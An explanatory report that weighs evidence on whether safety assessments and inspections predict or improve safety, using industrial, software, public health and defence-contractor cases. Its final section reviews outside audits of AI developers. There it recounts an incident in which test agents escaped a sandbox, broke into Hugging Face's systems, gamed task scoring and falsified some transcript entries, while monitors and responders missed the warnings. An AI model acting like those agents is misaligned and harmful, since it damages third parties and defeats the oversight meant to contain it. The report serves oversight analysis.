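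There is weaker evidence on the individual parts of the new system. When the bonus began in the second year, the pollution that auditors reported under the new system rose by about a quarter of a standard deviation relative to the old one. This suggests that the bonus helped, though something else that changed at the same time could have caused the rise. Back-checks may also have helped, because auditors who had recently experienced one reported more accurately at plants under the old system. Higher income alone is unlikely to explain the greater accuracy, because firms that worked under both systems had the extra money but still reported less accurately when the plant paid them.

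Defence contractors book their own assessments, much as plants did under Gujarat's old system. Assessors may face less pressure to be lenient for now, because a strict firm that loses a client can easily find another. Reuters reports that authorised firms are scarce and that contractors are scheduling assessments months ahead. Gujarat's auditors competed hard on price, and defence assessors may do the same as more firms enter the market.

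Random assignment and central payment would be fairly easy to copy in a process assessment, but back-checks would be harder. Two honest teams can expect similar numbers when they measure the same chimney ten days apart, whereas teams assessing how a bus depot controls its records will interview different people. Even the software assessors who shared their interviews often rated the answers differently. A bonus for matching a second team's findings would therefore partly reward luck, and it might encourage assessors to report only what any other team would be sure to find. It would be safer to back-check facts that leave little room for judgement, such as whether a second mechanic was on the roster on a given night.

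## Do higher assessment scores mean safer operation?

People who rely on assessments often make two claims at once. One is that scores predict outcomes, so a bus depot at level 3 will lose fewer wheels than a depot at level 1. The other is that assessment improves outcomes, so a depot will lose fewer wheels after a visit than it would have without one. Either claim can be true without the other. Dangerous depots may score lower even if nobody acts on the scores, and a visit may prompt a manager to hire a second night mechanic even if the score is meaningless.

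Effective assessment can make the scores look useless for predicting accidents. If the worst-scoring depots correct their faults and their vehicles then lose no more wheels than those of other depots, a researcher who compares the old scores with the later accidents will find no connection.

### Capability scores and software projects

El Emam and Birk (1999), in *Validating the ISO/IEC 15504 Measure of Software Requirements Analysis Process Capability*, tested whether capability scores predicted project performance, using data from the second phase of the SPICE trials. They used 56 projects in 29 organisations where assessors had rated requirements analysis, the work of establishing what a program has to do. Each project's capability score was the sum of its ratings for levels 1 to 3. After each assessment, its sponsor or a senior colleague rated the project's performance in six areas, from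 excellent to poor.

In this table, a positive correlation means that projects with higher capability performed better:

| Performance | Organisations with more than 50 IT staff (34 projects) | Smaller organisations (22 projects) |
|---|---|---|
| Staff productivity | 0.63 | 0.02 |
| Staff morale | 0.31 | −0.17 |
| Customer satisfaction | 0.06 | −0.21 |
| Keeping to budget | −0.01 | 0.02 |
| Keeping to schedule | −0.22 | 0.27 |
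| Satisfying the requirements | −0.26 | −0.30 |

El Emam and Birk tested a correlation further only if it reached 0.3 in the expected direction. In the larger organisations, capability's correlations with productivity and morale reached that threshold, but only the one with productivity was statistically significant. Capability accounted for about 39 per cent of the variation in productivity ratings there. In the smaller organisations, capability did not predict any of the outcomes measured.

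The last row matters most for safety, because a program that controls a brake or a pump has to do what its requirements say. Projects that scored well on analysing requirements did no better at satisfying them. The correlations were slightly negative in both groups, though chance could explain that. El Emam and Birk suggest that later work, such as checking the finished program, may affect the result more. If so, a high score for one process gives little assurance about the product.

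The sponsors probably knew the scores, so they may have rated projects that scored well more generously. But such generosity should have raised all six ratings, so it doesn't easily explain a strong result for productivity alone. The calculation also treated the 56 projects as independent, although some organisations contributed as many as eight, so the results are less certain than they appear.

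Most earlier studies used one overall score for many processes, which can hide differences in how strongly each process is related to performance. In an example by El Emam and Birk, an overall score for five processes has a correlation of 0.6 with performance, but one of the five could have a correlation of 0.95 and the other four only 0.25. The overall score would be good enough for a buyer who wants to pick the best supplier. But a manager who spent equally on improving all five processes would probably waste most of the money, and could not tell from the overall score which one mattered.

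Of the earlier studies El Emam and Birk review, the one most relevant to safety covered a single organisation. It found that projects that followed more of the CMM's practices delivered software with fewer defects, after allowing for the software's size and the staff's ability. Another study, of 15 projects in a single organisation, found no strong evidence that scores predicted performance. El Emam and Birk warn that other disappointing results may have gone unpublished.

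### Public health scores, wealth and size

Outside evaluations of countries' readiness for epidemics can be compared with more serious outcomes than productivity. In *Analysis of results from the Joint External Evaluation*, Gupta, Kraemer and colleagues (2018) combined the ratings for each of 55 countries into a single score and compared the scores with national statistics. A correlation of 1 would mean that the score ranked the countries in exactly the same order as a statistic did, and −1 would mean exactly the opposite order.

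| Compared with the outside score | All 55 countries | 23 African countries |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths of children under five | −0.87 | −0.59 |
| Healthy life lost to communicable disease | −0.83 | −0.17 |
| Life expectancy | 0.84 | 0.34 |
| National income per person | 0.81 | 0.17 |

Gupta and colleagues concluded that the evaluations probably measure public health capabilities accurately. But the score correlated with national income almost as closely as with health. Rich countries can afford the laboratories and trained epidemiologists that raise the score. They can also afford clean water and good nutrition, which keep children alive whether or not the country is ready for an epidemic.

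A confounder is a third factor that influences both the score and the outcome. Suppose six of the bus company's depots have new buses and lose one wheel each in ten years, while six have old buses and lose three each. Five of the depots with new buses have high scores, but only one of those with old buses does. The high-scoring depots lose an average of 1.3 wheels each and the low-scoring ones 2.7. Depots with buses of the same age lose the same number of wheels whatever their scores, even though the scores seem to predict safety very well across all twelve depots.

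Size can mislead in the same way. A depot with 200 buses will probably lose more wheels than one with 20, and it can more easily afford a clerk to keep its records in order. A researcher who counted lost wheels without dividing by the number of buses might wrongly conclude that keeping good records makes wheels more likely to come off.

Comparing countries that are more alike can reduce the influence of wealth. Within Africa, the score was significantly linked to only one health measure, child deaths. National income had little connection with the score there, so it can't easily explain that link. The other correlations may have weakened partly because African countries' scores vary less, which makes correlations harder to detect. Even the link with child deaths isn't strictly a prediction, because most of the health statistics predate the evaluations.

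### The test of COVID-19

Many countries had received their scores before COVID-19, which was the kind of emergency the evaluations were meant to prepare them for. *The Global Health Security index and Joint External Evaluation score* compares the outside scores, and a separate preparedness index published in October 2019, with COVID-19 deaths per million people in the first half of 2020. The two sets of scores correlated strongly with each other (0.82) but only weakly with deaths (0.37 and 0.31). The correlations with deaths were positive, so countries that looked better prepared tended, if anything, to report more deaths.

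A later study of 96 countries, *Evaluation of joint external evaluation to COVID-19 and other infectious diseases*, also found that the outside scores had limited value for predicting COVID-19 outcomes. Countries with higher scores tended to have lower death rates from other infectious diseases, but those diseases are more common in poor countries, so wealth may account for some of that link.

The result can reverse depending on when researchers count the deaths. Goldschmidt (2022), in *The Global Health Security Index*, compared scores on that separate index with death rates in the larger European Union countries and Britain. Early in the pandemic, higher-scoring countries had higher death rates (a correlation of 0.52). By the end of 2020 there was no connection, and by July 2021 higher-scoring countries had lower death rates (−0.55), although the scores had not changed. The virus may have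 reached well-connected countries first, and countries with good laboratories may have recorded deaths that others missed. Higher-scoring countries may also have vaccinated people faster. Data from a few European countries can't settle which of these explanations is right, but they show that the poor results from the first half of 2020 came too early to judge the index fairly.

COVID-19 was also only one pandemic, and national policy, the age of the population and luck all affected how countries fared, so we can't tell from it whether the scores will predict outcomes in the next one.

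### Why accidents rarely settle the question

Most safety-critical industries don't have even one event on that scale to learn from. Suppose 100 plants have high scores and 100 have low scores, and each year a serious accident happens at 1 in 1,000 high-scoring plants and 2 in 1,000 low-scoring plants. Over ten years, researchers can expect one accident in the high-scoring group and two in the low-scoring group. There is a 39 per cent chance that the high-scoring group will have at least as many accidents as the low-scoring group, even though its plants are safer.

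The researchers would need about 70 accidents to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting this difference with the usual statistical test. At three per decade, that would take more than 200 years, and by then the plants, standards and assessors would all have changed.

Researchers therefore turn to events that happen more often. Ball and his colleagues studied recalls of medical devices, which were common enough to show that a good result on an inspector's first visit predicted a lower risk of a recall. This is some of the best evidence that assessments can predict safety problems. But common events may have different causes from rare ones. BP overlooked this when it took falling injury rates as a sign that explosions at its refineries were unlikely.

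### Inspections chosen by lottery

Researchers can more easily test whether assessment improves safety, because they can compare workplaces that had a visit with those that did not. A simple comparison is not enough, though, because inspectors often visit workplaces that have just had an accident. Accident rates usually fall after a bad year even without a visit, so researchers can credit the inspector with an improvement that would have happened anyway.

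California's workplace safety regulator avoided this problem by inspecting some randomly chosen workplaces in dangerous industries. *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 of these with 409 similar workplaces that the regulator had not chosen. After an inspection, injuries fell by 9.4 per cent (margin of error 2.1 to 17.7 per cent) and the cost of injuries fell by 26 per cent (8 to 51 per cent), relative to the comparison group.

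The researchers counted workers' compensation claims rather than using the injury logs that employers keep for the regulator. In testimony to Congress under the same title, Levine (2012) explained that inspectors often tell employers to keep fuller logs, so a successful inspection can make injuries appear to rise. In the late 1980s, after the federal regulator fined a few large plants millions of dollars for poor records, reported injury rates at very large factories more than doubled.

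The Department of Labor rated the study's evidence as "moderate", although Levine called the study a randomised trial, the "gold standard" of evidence. The regulator had chosen the inspected firms at random, but the researchers did not have the list it had drawn them from, so they had to select the comparison firms themselves. The department gave the lower rating for this reason. The inspected and comparison firms had similar injury rates and trends before the inspections, which makes a large bias unlikely.

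Random selection in a federal inspection programme allowed a stricter test. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) listed workplaces with very high injury rates, and software chose some at random where a local office could not visit them all. The same three researchers studied 13,251 of these workplaces with support from a foundation, Arnold Ventures. Arnold Ventures' *A randomized controlled trial of workplace health and safety inspections* reports that workplaces chosen for inspection had 3 per cent fewer injuries serious enough to keep someone off work than those not chosen. If inspections had no effect, chance would produce a difference this large about 7 per cent of the time, so the result is suggestive but falls short of the usual standard for statistical significance.

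Yet Johnson, Levine and Toffel (2023), in *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting*, report that each inspection under this programme led to 9 per cent fewer serious injuries over five years. The two figures differ partly because the 3 per cent is an average for all the workplaces that the lottery chose, including those not inspected. According to the paper's online appendix, inspectors had visited 78 per cent of the chosen workplaces in the published sample within four years of the lottery year, and 28 per cent of the others. Dividing 3 per cent by this gap of 50 percentage points gives an effect of about 6 per cent per inspection. The rest of the difference presumably comes from the longer period and other changes in the calculation. The researchers had registered their plan for the 3 per cent figure in advance, so it is less open to choices made after they had seen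 the data.

Employers reported these injury figures themselves. An employer who has just been inspected might record injuries more fully, which would hide a real improvement. The employer could also leave some out to avoid another visit, which would make safety seem to improve when it hadn't. The researchers focused on serious injuries because these are harder to leave out.

Other studies of the same programme had mixed results. Li and Singleton (2019), in *The Effect of Workplace Inspections on Worker Safety*, compared workplaces just above and just below the injury rate at which OSHA targeted them for inspection. The two groups were otherwise nearly the same, but those above the cut-off were much more likely to be inspected. Li and Singleton found that inspections reduced the rate of injuries that led to time off or restricted work. However, Peto, Hoesly and colleagues (2016), in *Evaluation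 of the Occupational Safety and Health Administration's Site-Specific Targeting Program*, found no statistically significant effect in either a separate randomised trial or a cut-off study. The Department of Labor reports that the trial had 2,520 workplaces. That is less than a fifth as many as in the trial Arnold Ventures supported, so it could easily have missed an effect of a few per cent.

Together, these studies make it likely that an inspection prevents some injuries, probably between 3 and 10 per cent of them. They don't test whether scores predict safety. They also don't show that an assessment without penalties would have the same effect, because OSHA's inspectors arrived unannounced and the agency typically fined employers for violations. A peer reviewer's confidential report gives managers a weaker reason to act. And the studies measured workplace injuries, which are far more common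 than reactor accidents or refinery explosions and may respond differently to inspections.

### Certificates that safe sites are more likely to get

Organisations that run voluntary schemes often cite their members' good safety records. OSHA's Voluntary Protection Programs, which recognise good safety management, require workplaces to have injury rates below their industry average to join and to stay in. OSHA reports that members' rates are far below average, but they would be below average even if the programmes did nothing.

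Levine shows that a fall in members' injury rates doesn't prove that a scheme works. Suppose 100 firms with average injury rates adopt a scheme's methods, and the methods have no effect. Two years later, some firms will have lower rates by chance, and only those can join. Each member can then truthfully report that its injuries fell after it adopted the methods. To test the scheme properly, a researcher would have to follow all 100 firms, including those that tried and failed to qualify.

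Similarly, if accredited hospitals had lower death rates, the reason might be that they were larger or richer, or treated patients who were less ill, rather than accreditation. Accreditors also miss many serious deficiencies, so accreditation is weak evidence that a hospital has none.

Unannounced surveys allow a better comparison, between patients admitted during the week of a survey and patients admitted to the same hospital in the weeks before and after. The hospital's size and wealth hardly change in a month, and hospital deaths are common enough to compare. A lower death rate in survey weeks would suggest that staff take more care when surveyors are watching. If the rate went back up the next week, patients admitted at other times would have gained little. But this comparison can't detect improvements that a hospital made months earlier to prepare for the survey, or show whether hospitals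 with better survey results are safer.

### Does assessment turn safety work into paperwork?

Critics object that assessment can make an organisation less safe by diverting effort into paperwork. If a depot's night mechanic has to spend an hour of each shift on new forms, he has an hour less to work on wheels. The forms may raise the depot's score while the wheels on its vehicles get looser.

The survey of assessed software organisations by Goldenson and colleagues offers some evidence that assessment does not lead to more bureaucracy. More than 80 per cent of respondents said that their processes had not become more bureaucratic, and only 4 per cent said that the assessment had been counterproductive. In the commercial and government sectors, organisations at higher levels had fewer paperwork requirements. Those in charge of process improvement had an obvious reason to give favourable answers,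 but the survey also included project managers and senior developers, whose answers did not differ consistently from theirs.

This evidence is reassuring about software companies in the 1990s, but it is opinion and doesn't measure how much time people took away from safety work. The burden may also be heavier for small organisations. El Emam and Birk cite concerns that small companies could not afford a separate quality department and formal written procedures, and they found no benefit from higher capability in small organisations. Other studies they review found that size made no difference, and one found that standard procedures helped small organisations but not large ones.

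The studies of workplace inspections give better evidence on harm because they measured injuries. If inspections had diverted more effort from safety than they added, injuries should have risen, but none of the studies found a rise. However, OSHA's inspectors walked round the workplace looking for hazards, so an employer could not satisfy them with documents alone. An assessment that relies mainly on documents gives managers more reason to spend their time on documents. To find out whether that makes work less safe, the bus company could choose six of its twelve depots at random for a document-based assessment, then check the tightness of wheel nuts at all twelve. Loose nuts, unlike lost wheels, might be common enough to give an answer within a year.

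## How can self-assessment and outside assessment be combined, and what does each cost?

Many safety-critical industries use both self-assessment and outside assessment. Outsiders are stricter than insiders, who tend to score themselves too high. But outsiders see only a few days of work, while insiders are always present.

### Ways to divide the work

Nuclear plants, British government departments and countries preparing for epidemics assess themselves first, and outsiders then verify the result. If the insiders admit to weaknesses, the outsiders have less to check. For example, a contractor that admits to missing 28 of the 110 cybersecurity requirements leaves 82 to check, which is about a quarter less work if each requirement takes equally long. The bus company's outside team could choose its own depots and job cards on the first day and wait until the second to open the self-assessment,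 so that it doesn't look only where the insiders have looked.

Many schemes also require frequent self-assessments between outside visits that are years apart, because new weaknesses can appear at any time. If outsiders visit the bus company every three years, a weakness that only they can find will last 18 months on average. A weakness that insiders have an even chance of noticing at each quarterly check will last about four and a half months. The second figure assumes that the checks are independent, but a manager who sees nothing wrong with one mechanic signing twice will approve it every quarter until the outsiders arrive.

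A cheaper arrangement is to accept self-scores, check some at random and punish anyone who exaggerated. Even a few checks can influence every depot, because no manager knows whether his will be checked.

An organisation can also reserve outside assessment for work above a certain level of risk. The bus company could have outsiders examine wheels and brakes, and let depots assess their own cleaning. This puts scarce assessors where a failure would do most harm, but somebody has to set the risk threshold correctly. The US defence department is extending the idea to its financial oversight of contractors. Holland & Knight's *DOW Memo Signals Major Push Toward Commercial Accounting, Fixed Pricing* describes a September 2026 order to base audits on risk and to accept an outside accounting firm's certification in place of a separate departmental review.

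### Why the defence department stopped relying on self-scores

The department's certification scheme for contractors, CMMC, was designed to combine self-assessment, periodic outside visits and a risk threshold. According to *What the CMMC Pause Means for the Defense Industrial Base*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS, contractors have had to meet the federal security standard since 2017, but for eight years the government largely relied on their own reports.

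In 2019 the Defense Department's inspector general found that contractors were not consistently meeting cybersecurity requirements. The department responded by creating CMMC in 2020, according to *Defense Contractor Cybersecurity* (2026), a report by GAO, Congress's auditors. A 2022 review of ten research contractors found all ten in violation. A single minor failure counts as a violation, but the result still gave the department good reason not to rely only on contractors' self-assessments.

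Companies complained that the first version of CMMC was too complex and expensive. The department announced a simpler one in 2021 and made it final in 2024. It has three levels, which depend on the information a contractor handles and not, like the capability levels described earlier, on how well it works:

| Level | Information the contractor handles | Requirements | Who assesses, and how often |
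|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Contract information not meant for the public | 15 | The contractor, every year |
| 2 | Sensitive but unclassified information | 110 | The contractor or an outside firm, depending on the information, every three years |
| 3 | The most critical sensitive information | 134 | The department's own assessors, every three years |

At every level, the contractor must also affirm each year that it still meets the requirements. An affirmation can be wrong for the same reasons as a self-score, so a weakness that appears just after an outside visit could still last almost three years.

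The department planned to introduce the scheme in four phases. In the first, which began on 10 November 2025, it started to make CMMC a condition of contracts but let contractors assess themselves. From November 2026, many contractors at level 2 would have needed an outside assessment.

### Too few assessors?

In March 2026 GAO warned that the department had no documented plan for a shortage of private assessors. In December 2025 there were 92 authorised firms and 633 certified assessors, 290 of whom were qualified to lead a team. About 80,000 contractors needed level 2 certification (Smith, 2026, *GAO Raises Concerns Over CMMC Assessor Capacity Amid Phased Rollout*). If all of them needed an outside visit every three years, each qualified leader would have to complete about 92 assessments a year, or nearly two a week.

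Officials told GAO that the department could issue waivers if problems arose. GAO objected that waivers would do nothing about the shortage, and that too many could defeat the scheme's purpose of verifying contractors' claims. The department accepted the recommendation to plan for such risks.

Magna5's *The CMMC Pause is Not a Pass* (2026), a press release from a company that sells security services to contractors, claims that many assessment firms had had openings for months because contractors were not ready. Reuters had reported that contractors were booking months ahead. Both could be true of different firms. Free appointments before the deadline would not show that there were enough assessors for the rush likely to follow.

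### The suspension

On 13 July 2026 the department, which the Trump administration has renamed the Department of War, suspended the second phase and began a 60-day review. Its chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, said "prohibitive compliance costs" and a severe shortage of assessors were driving small companies out of defence work, according to MeriTalk's *DOD CMMC Task Force Seeks Industry Input on Cybersecurity Reforms*. Suppliers had told Reuters much the same earlier in the year, in a story carried by CNA.

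While the suspension lasts, officials who buy for the Department of War may require only self-assessments. National Law Review notes that they may not require level 3 assessments either, so the suspension also covers the most critical information. The security requirements have not changed, and the department says it will enforce them through self-assessments and "select government-led assessments".

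A memo of 3 September made the pause binding. It directs contracting officers to remove requirements for outside assessment from open tenders and existing contracts, according to MeriTalk, a news outlet that covers government technology.

Large companies can still require certificates from their own suppliers. MeriTalk's *DIB Organizations Continue CMMC Efforts Despite Phase 2 Pause* reports a Redspin survey in which only 23 per cent of prime contractors, which deal directly with the department, said they were relaxing their requirements. Another 40 per cent were undecided. Redspin carries out these assessments, so it has an interest in showing continued demand for them, and the companies that answered may be keener on certification than most.

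### What the money pays for

Published cost figures for a small firm differ by a factor of 19, mainly because they cover different things:

| Source of the figure | Amount | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Defence department | About $31,000 | The outside assessor's fee for a first level 2 assessment |
| Defence department | About $102,000 | That fee, plus preparation, documents and staff time |
| Quote to one five-person company | Just under $200,000 | Preparation, the assessor and any repairs needed to pass |
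| Small Business Administration | About $388,600 | Compliance for a firm that may assess itself |
| Small Business Administration | $593,800 | Compliance for a firm that needs outside certification |

According to the Small Business Administration's figures, a firm that assesses itself still pays about 65 per cent as much as one that needs an outside certificate. The $205,200 difference may include the cost of stronger security as well as the outside assessment, because firms that need a certificate may hold more sensitive information.

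CSIS points out that some critics confuse the cost of the assessment with the larger cost of meeting the standard. The department left new systems, security staff and repairs out of its $102,000 figure because contractors should have paid for them already. If a contractor meets the requirements, ending outside assessment should save it roughly that amount. A much larger saving would suggest that it had not done the security work already required of it.

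Even $102,000 is a large expense for a company with five employees. A contractor on a fixed-price contract has to recover the money through future bids, and a newcomer may have to spend it before winning any work. Prime contractors have also demanded level 2 from small suppliers whose work did not involve sensitive information, in case their later work did. These are good arguments for loans, grants or a narrower threshold, but weaker ones for accepting self-scores from companies that hold weapons data.

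Davies also objected in September that "compliance doesn't equal security" and described compliance as a check at one point in time. She is right that such a check is limited, but a self-assessment against the same 110 requirements has the same limits.

### After the 60 days

The review period ended on 11 September. The department had received more than 1,100 responses, and Davies said over half favoured a pause and some reform. The department had asked specifically how to reduce the burden, so companies that found the scheme burdensome were probably more likely to reply.

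In late October, Federal News Network's *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC* (2026) reported that DoD's task force had outlined several short- and medium-term steps. *CMMC Pause*, a summary of that outlet's reporting by the security company Hive Systems, says these included clearer guidance for assessors, credit for work done under other security standards and a narrower restart of the second phase. DoD had approved none of them. Internal summaries of 997 responses showed that companies often complained about software licences, specialised systems, documentation and uncertainty over which information needed protection, and some complained about assessors' fees.

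The pause was still in force on 18 November, when small contractors testified to a House subcommittee. Lyndon Lattie, whose five-person company had received the $200,000 quote, said the task force had concluded that clearer marking of sensitive information could most reduce the number of companies facing these costs (MeriTalk, *Small Defense Contractors Urge Pentagon to Fix CMMC Data Marking*). Outside assessment would remain, but fewer companies would need it.

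### How many checks would keep contractors honest?

For now the department relies on self-scores, occasional government checks and the threat of prosecution. A short calculation shows how often it would have to check.

Suppose a contractor can gain G = $200,000 in profit by inflating its score, and will pay a penalty of F = $2 million if the department checks. If p is the chance of a check, the penalty it expects is p × F. A contractor that cares only about money will report truthfully when this exceeds the gain:

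p × F > G, so p > G / F = 200,000 / 2,000,000 = 10 per cent

At a 5 per cent chance of a check, the expected penalty is $100,000, which is less than the $200,000 the contractor gains by exaggerating. At 15 per cent, the expected penalty rises to $300,000, so the contractor does better to report honestly. If the contractor would also lose the $200,000 when caught, the threshold falls from 10 per cent to about 9 per cent.

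The real rate of checking seems to have been far lower. The department's centre had assessed roughly 300 contractors, less than 0.4 per cent of the 80,000. At that rate, the penalty would have to exceed $53 million to deter the contractor in the example. ILC Dover and ILC Astrospace agreed in November 2026 to pay $13 million, the largest settlement so far in the Justice Department's campaign against cybersecurity fraud, according to Steptoe's *The Cost Of Cyber Noncompliance* (2026).

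That case followed a whistleblower's lawsuit, as the MORSECORP case did. The chance of exposure is therefore higher than the rate of official checks suggests, although nobody knows by how much. Legal 500's *DOJ Reaches $13 Million False Claims Act Settlement With Defense Contractors* (2026) notes that the government's allegations against ILC did not mention any cyberattack or data breach. A contractor can't assume, then, that avoiding a breach will keep it safe from such a case.

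Other facts raise the threshold. If a check has only a 65 per cent chance of exposing the inflated score, the department must check about 15 per cent of contractors instead of 10. A small company may go bankrupt before it pays $2 million, and if it can lose only $500,000, the threshold is 40 per cent. Contractors also act on the risk they perceive. Kiteworks, a security technology company, surveyed 273 of them just after the suspension and found that 48 per cent did not know they still had to assess themselves, according to MeriTalk's *Report Finds Defense Contractors Unprepared for CMMC Compliance*.

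### Weaknesses a firm does not know it has

The calculation's most serious flaw is that it assumes every false score is deliberate. Suppose a contractor fails 28 requirements but knows about only 16 of them. A large enough penalty may persuade it to report those 16, but no penalty can make it report the 12 it doesn't know about. If the department checks one contractor in ten, outside assessors can't find such weaknesses at the other nine.

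Unjustified confidence may be common. In the Kiteworks survey, 96 per cent of contractors were confident that their self-scores would hold up in a review, but only 60 per cent said they had a current score on file. The exact figures may be unreliable, because Kiteworks sells products to worried contractors and CyberSheath's survey found much less confidence. Still, some contractors were evidently confident about a score they had not submitted or had allowed to expire.

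Penalties can encourage a firm to look harder for weaknesses, for example by hiring a consultant, as MORSECORP did. But a manager who fears prosecution for knowingly reporting a false score may prefer not to investigate. Punishing honest mistakes as well would remove this reason not to investigate, but would make defence work riskier for careful small companies. A safer approach is to let firms correct a score without penalty before anyone else checks it, and to punish those that don't correct a score they know is wrong.

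Even when random checks are too rare to deter anyone, they can also be used to estimate the average gap between self-scores and outside scores. If that gap has a standard deviation of 60 points, 200 checks would be enough to estimate the average to within about 8 points, on a scale that runs from −203 to 110. The department could then use this evidence to decide which contractors need outside assessment. But its "select" assessments will give an unbiased estimate only if it chooses the contractors at random.

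## What have outside reviews of AI developers' safety processes found?

Companies that develop advanced AI also rely on processes that can fail, such as those for deciding whether a new model is safe enough to release, keeping models under test away from the internet, and responding when a monitoring tool raises an alarm. A process audit of an AI developer is an outside check of how the company makes and carries out such decisions. Outsiders have mostly done model evaluations instead, which test what a model can do or tends to do. At the bus company, a model evaluation would correspond to inspecting a bus, and a process audit to comparing the job cards with the roster.

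### Four kinds of outside review

Much of the published work comes from METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California. In one model evaluation, METR (2026) had remote access to Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 for ten business days before its release and gave it five tasks, mainly to judge how much the model could speed up AI research. METR took no payment. It drafted a summary that Anthropic could review and edit, and METR approved the final text. METR said it was not trying to verify whether Anthropic had complied with its own policies, so the test provides little evidence about the company's procedures.

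A review of a company's risk report comes closer to an audit. The report explains why the company considers the danger from its models acceptable, and reviewers compare that reasoning with private evidence. METR did such a review at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). METR saw data on training, computing power and unreleased models, and interviewed staff.

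Outsiders may also investigate after an incident. They can then read records of what happened, but only for a case that has visibly gone wrong, and the company usually decides which questions they may ask.

Ratings compiled from public documents are the least like an audit. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, bases the grades in its AI Safety Index on public documents and AI companies' answers to questions. The raters don't need permission and can apply one standard to every company. But a published policy shows only what a company intends to do, and the company's answers are a form of self-assessment. If a company doesn't answer, a low grade may reflect the missing answers rather than the company's practices.

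| Kind of review | What the reviewers see | Who pays | What they can learn about procedures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model evaluation | The model, often shortly before release | METR takes no fee | Very little |
| Review of a risk report | Private data and interviews | METR takes no fee | Whether the company's conclusions fit its evidence |
| Incident investigation | Records of one event and interviews | METR takes no fee, but uses the company's models free of charge | What went wrong in one case, within the agreed scope |
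| Public rating | Public documents and companies' answers | The rater | What the company says it does |

None of these is like an appraisal in the software industry, where assessors compare a sample of ordinary work with a published set of practices.

### OpenAI's account of the Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit weaknesses in software. AI agents, models that carry out tasks with software tools, escaped the closed test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI published a technical report on the incident on 26 August. METR published a separate investigation with Redwood Research, an AI safety research group, on the same day, so readers can compare OpenAI's own account with an outside one.

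OpenAI described a series of warnings:

- Late May: an internal team saw agents communicating through a channel not meant for that purpose, and noticed internet access that the rules did not allow.
- 27 June: a security tool raised an alarm. Responders traced the activity to a security test, but on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop it.
- 5 July: after a shared service had broken down, responders discovered that someone had gained administrator-level control of it. OpenAI closed the weaknesses it had found and resumed the tests on 7 July.
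- 11 to 13 July: agents broke into parts of Hugging Face's live systems.
- 16 July: Hugging Face announced that it had suffered an attack. OpenAI got in touch the next day as a customer worried about its own data.
- 19 and 20 July: another alarm led OpenAI to investigate, and it found evidence that its own agents were involved.

The June alarm came two weeks before the break-in, but OpenAI did not learn that its agents were involved until a week after the break-in ended. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concluded from the report that the company had missed some warnings and failed to act on others.

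The responders on 27 June recognised that agents were using the service to communicate. Yet when OpenAI repaired the service on 5 and 6 July, the leaders responsible for incident response still did not realise this or understand why it mattered. Boeing had a similar weakness. Its mechanics knew about the missing tool, but the company did not act on what they knew. An assessor who had asked OpenAI in June whether it had a monitoring tool and staff on call would have found that it had both.

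OpenAI's monitoring also had a gap. The company already had software that scanned models' written reasoning for signs of trouble, but had used it mainly on internal coding work and less on research tests.

These admissions are fairly believable because they make OpenAI look bad. Its more favourable claims need an outside check. OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. It also says the instructions and software it uses in its products cut the models' tendency to break into systems by about 99 per cent in early experiments. But OpenAI ran these tests after it knew what had gone wrong, so they do not show how well the safeguards would handle a new kind of incident.

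OpenAI (2026) said in July that a committee of its board was overseeing its review and that outside advisers, including the security company CrowdStrike, were helping to check the findings. According to the technical report, OpenAI had retained CrowdStrike to assist its lawyers. CrowdStrike's staff were outsiders in that they were not OpenAI employees, but they were working for the company under investigation.

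### What METR and Redwood added

Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, reported that OpenAI asked for the outside investigation by METR and Redwood and limited it to the period around the attack. According to her article, their report is 91 pages long and OpenAI's is 37. But the METR and Redwood report contains much less about the company's processes.

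METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) sets out the terms of its review at OpenAI. Two METR researchers and one from Redwood spent six days there and answered seven agreed questions, nearly all about what the agents did and why. The agreement excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the security damage, the quality of OpenAI's own investigation and its planned repairs. METR had earlier argued for a much broader kind of investigation. According to The Decoder, it wanted investigators to ask whether a developer's planned countermeasures would deal with the root causes, and said a full investigation might take weeks or months.

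| Question | OpenAI | METR and Redwood |
|---|---|---|
| How did staff respond to early warnings? | They did not stop the test on 27 June, and resumed testing on 7 July after repairs | They describe the July breakdown and restart but do not judge the response |
| Would the usual safeguards have helped? | Yes, they would have flagged the activity | Probably, but this was outside the agreed scope |
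| Did the test itself contribute? | Yes: no model had ever solved 198 of its 898 tasks | Yes: the test's creators thought 30 to 40 per cent of the target programs could not be exploited as intended |
| Why did agents attack Hugging Face? | To find answers to the tasks | Mainly to learn how the scoring worked |
| Did agents falsify records? | They tried, but did not affect the logs that graders and monitors use | About 7 per cent of the transcripts contained small falsified entries |

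According to both accounts, tasks with no proper solution pushed the agents towards cheating. OpenAI had not meant to set impossible tasks, and checking the test before using it might have caught some of them.

METR also found a weakness in the scoring. The instructions told agents to solve each task in one specific way and warned that other methods would fail. But as METR understood it, OpenAI's scoring did not check which method an agent had used, so an agent that got the answer by cheating could have received full marks. Such a score would overstate the model's skill at the intended task, and OpenAI uses these tests to decide what safeguards a model needs.

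Forlini noticed that OpenAI's report left out the exact instructions the company had given the agents. METR's report describes some of what those instructions said, giving readers more detail than OpenAI's report alone.

The disagreement about motive is smaller than it looks, because most of the agents studied had both motives. METR used AI to classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour, and found that 97 showed an interest in the scoring and 89 in finding solutions or related records. METR did not have time to check the classifications carefully. The distinction between the motives still affects the remedy, because hiding the answers more securely would not stop an agent that is trying to deceive the scorer.

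The two statements about falsified records can both be true if OpenAI's monitors use different logs from the transcripts METR received. METR could not check this because it had no direct access to OpenAI's systems. It also could not rule out that agents had later altered some records without leaving a trace.

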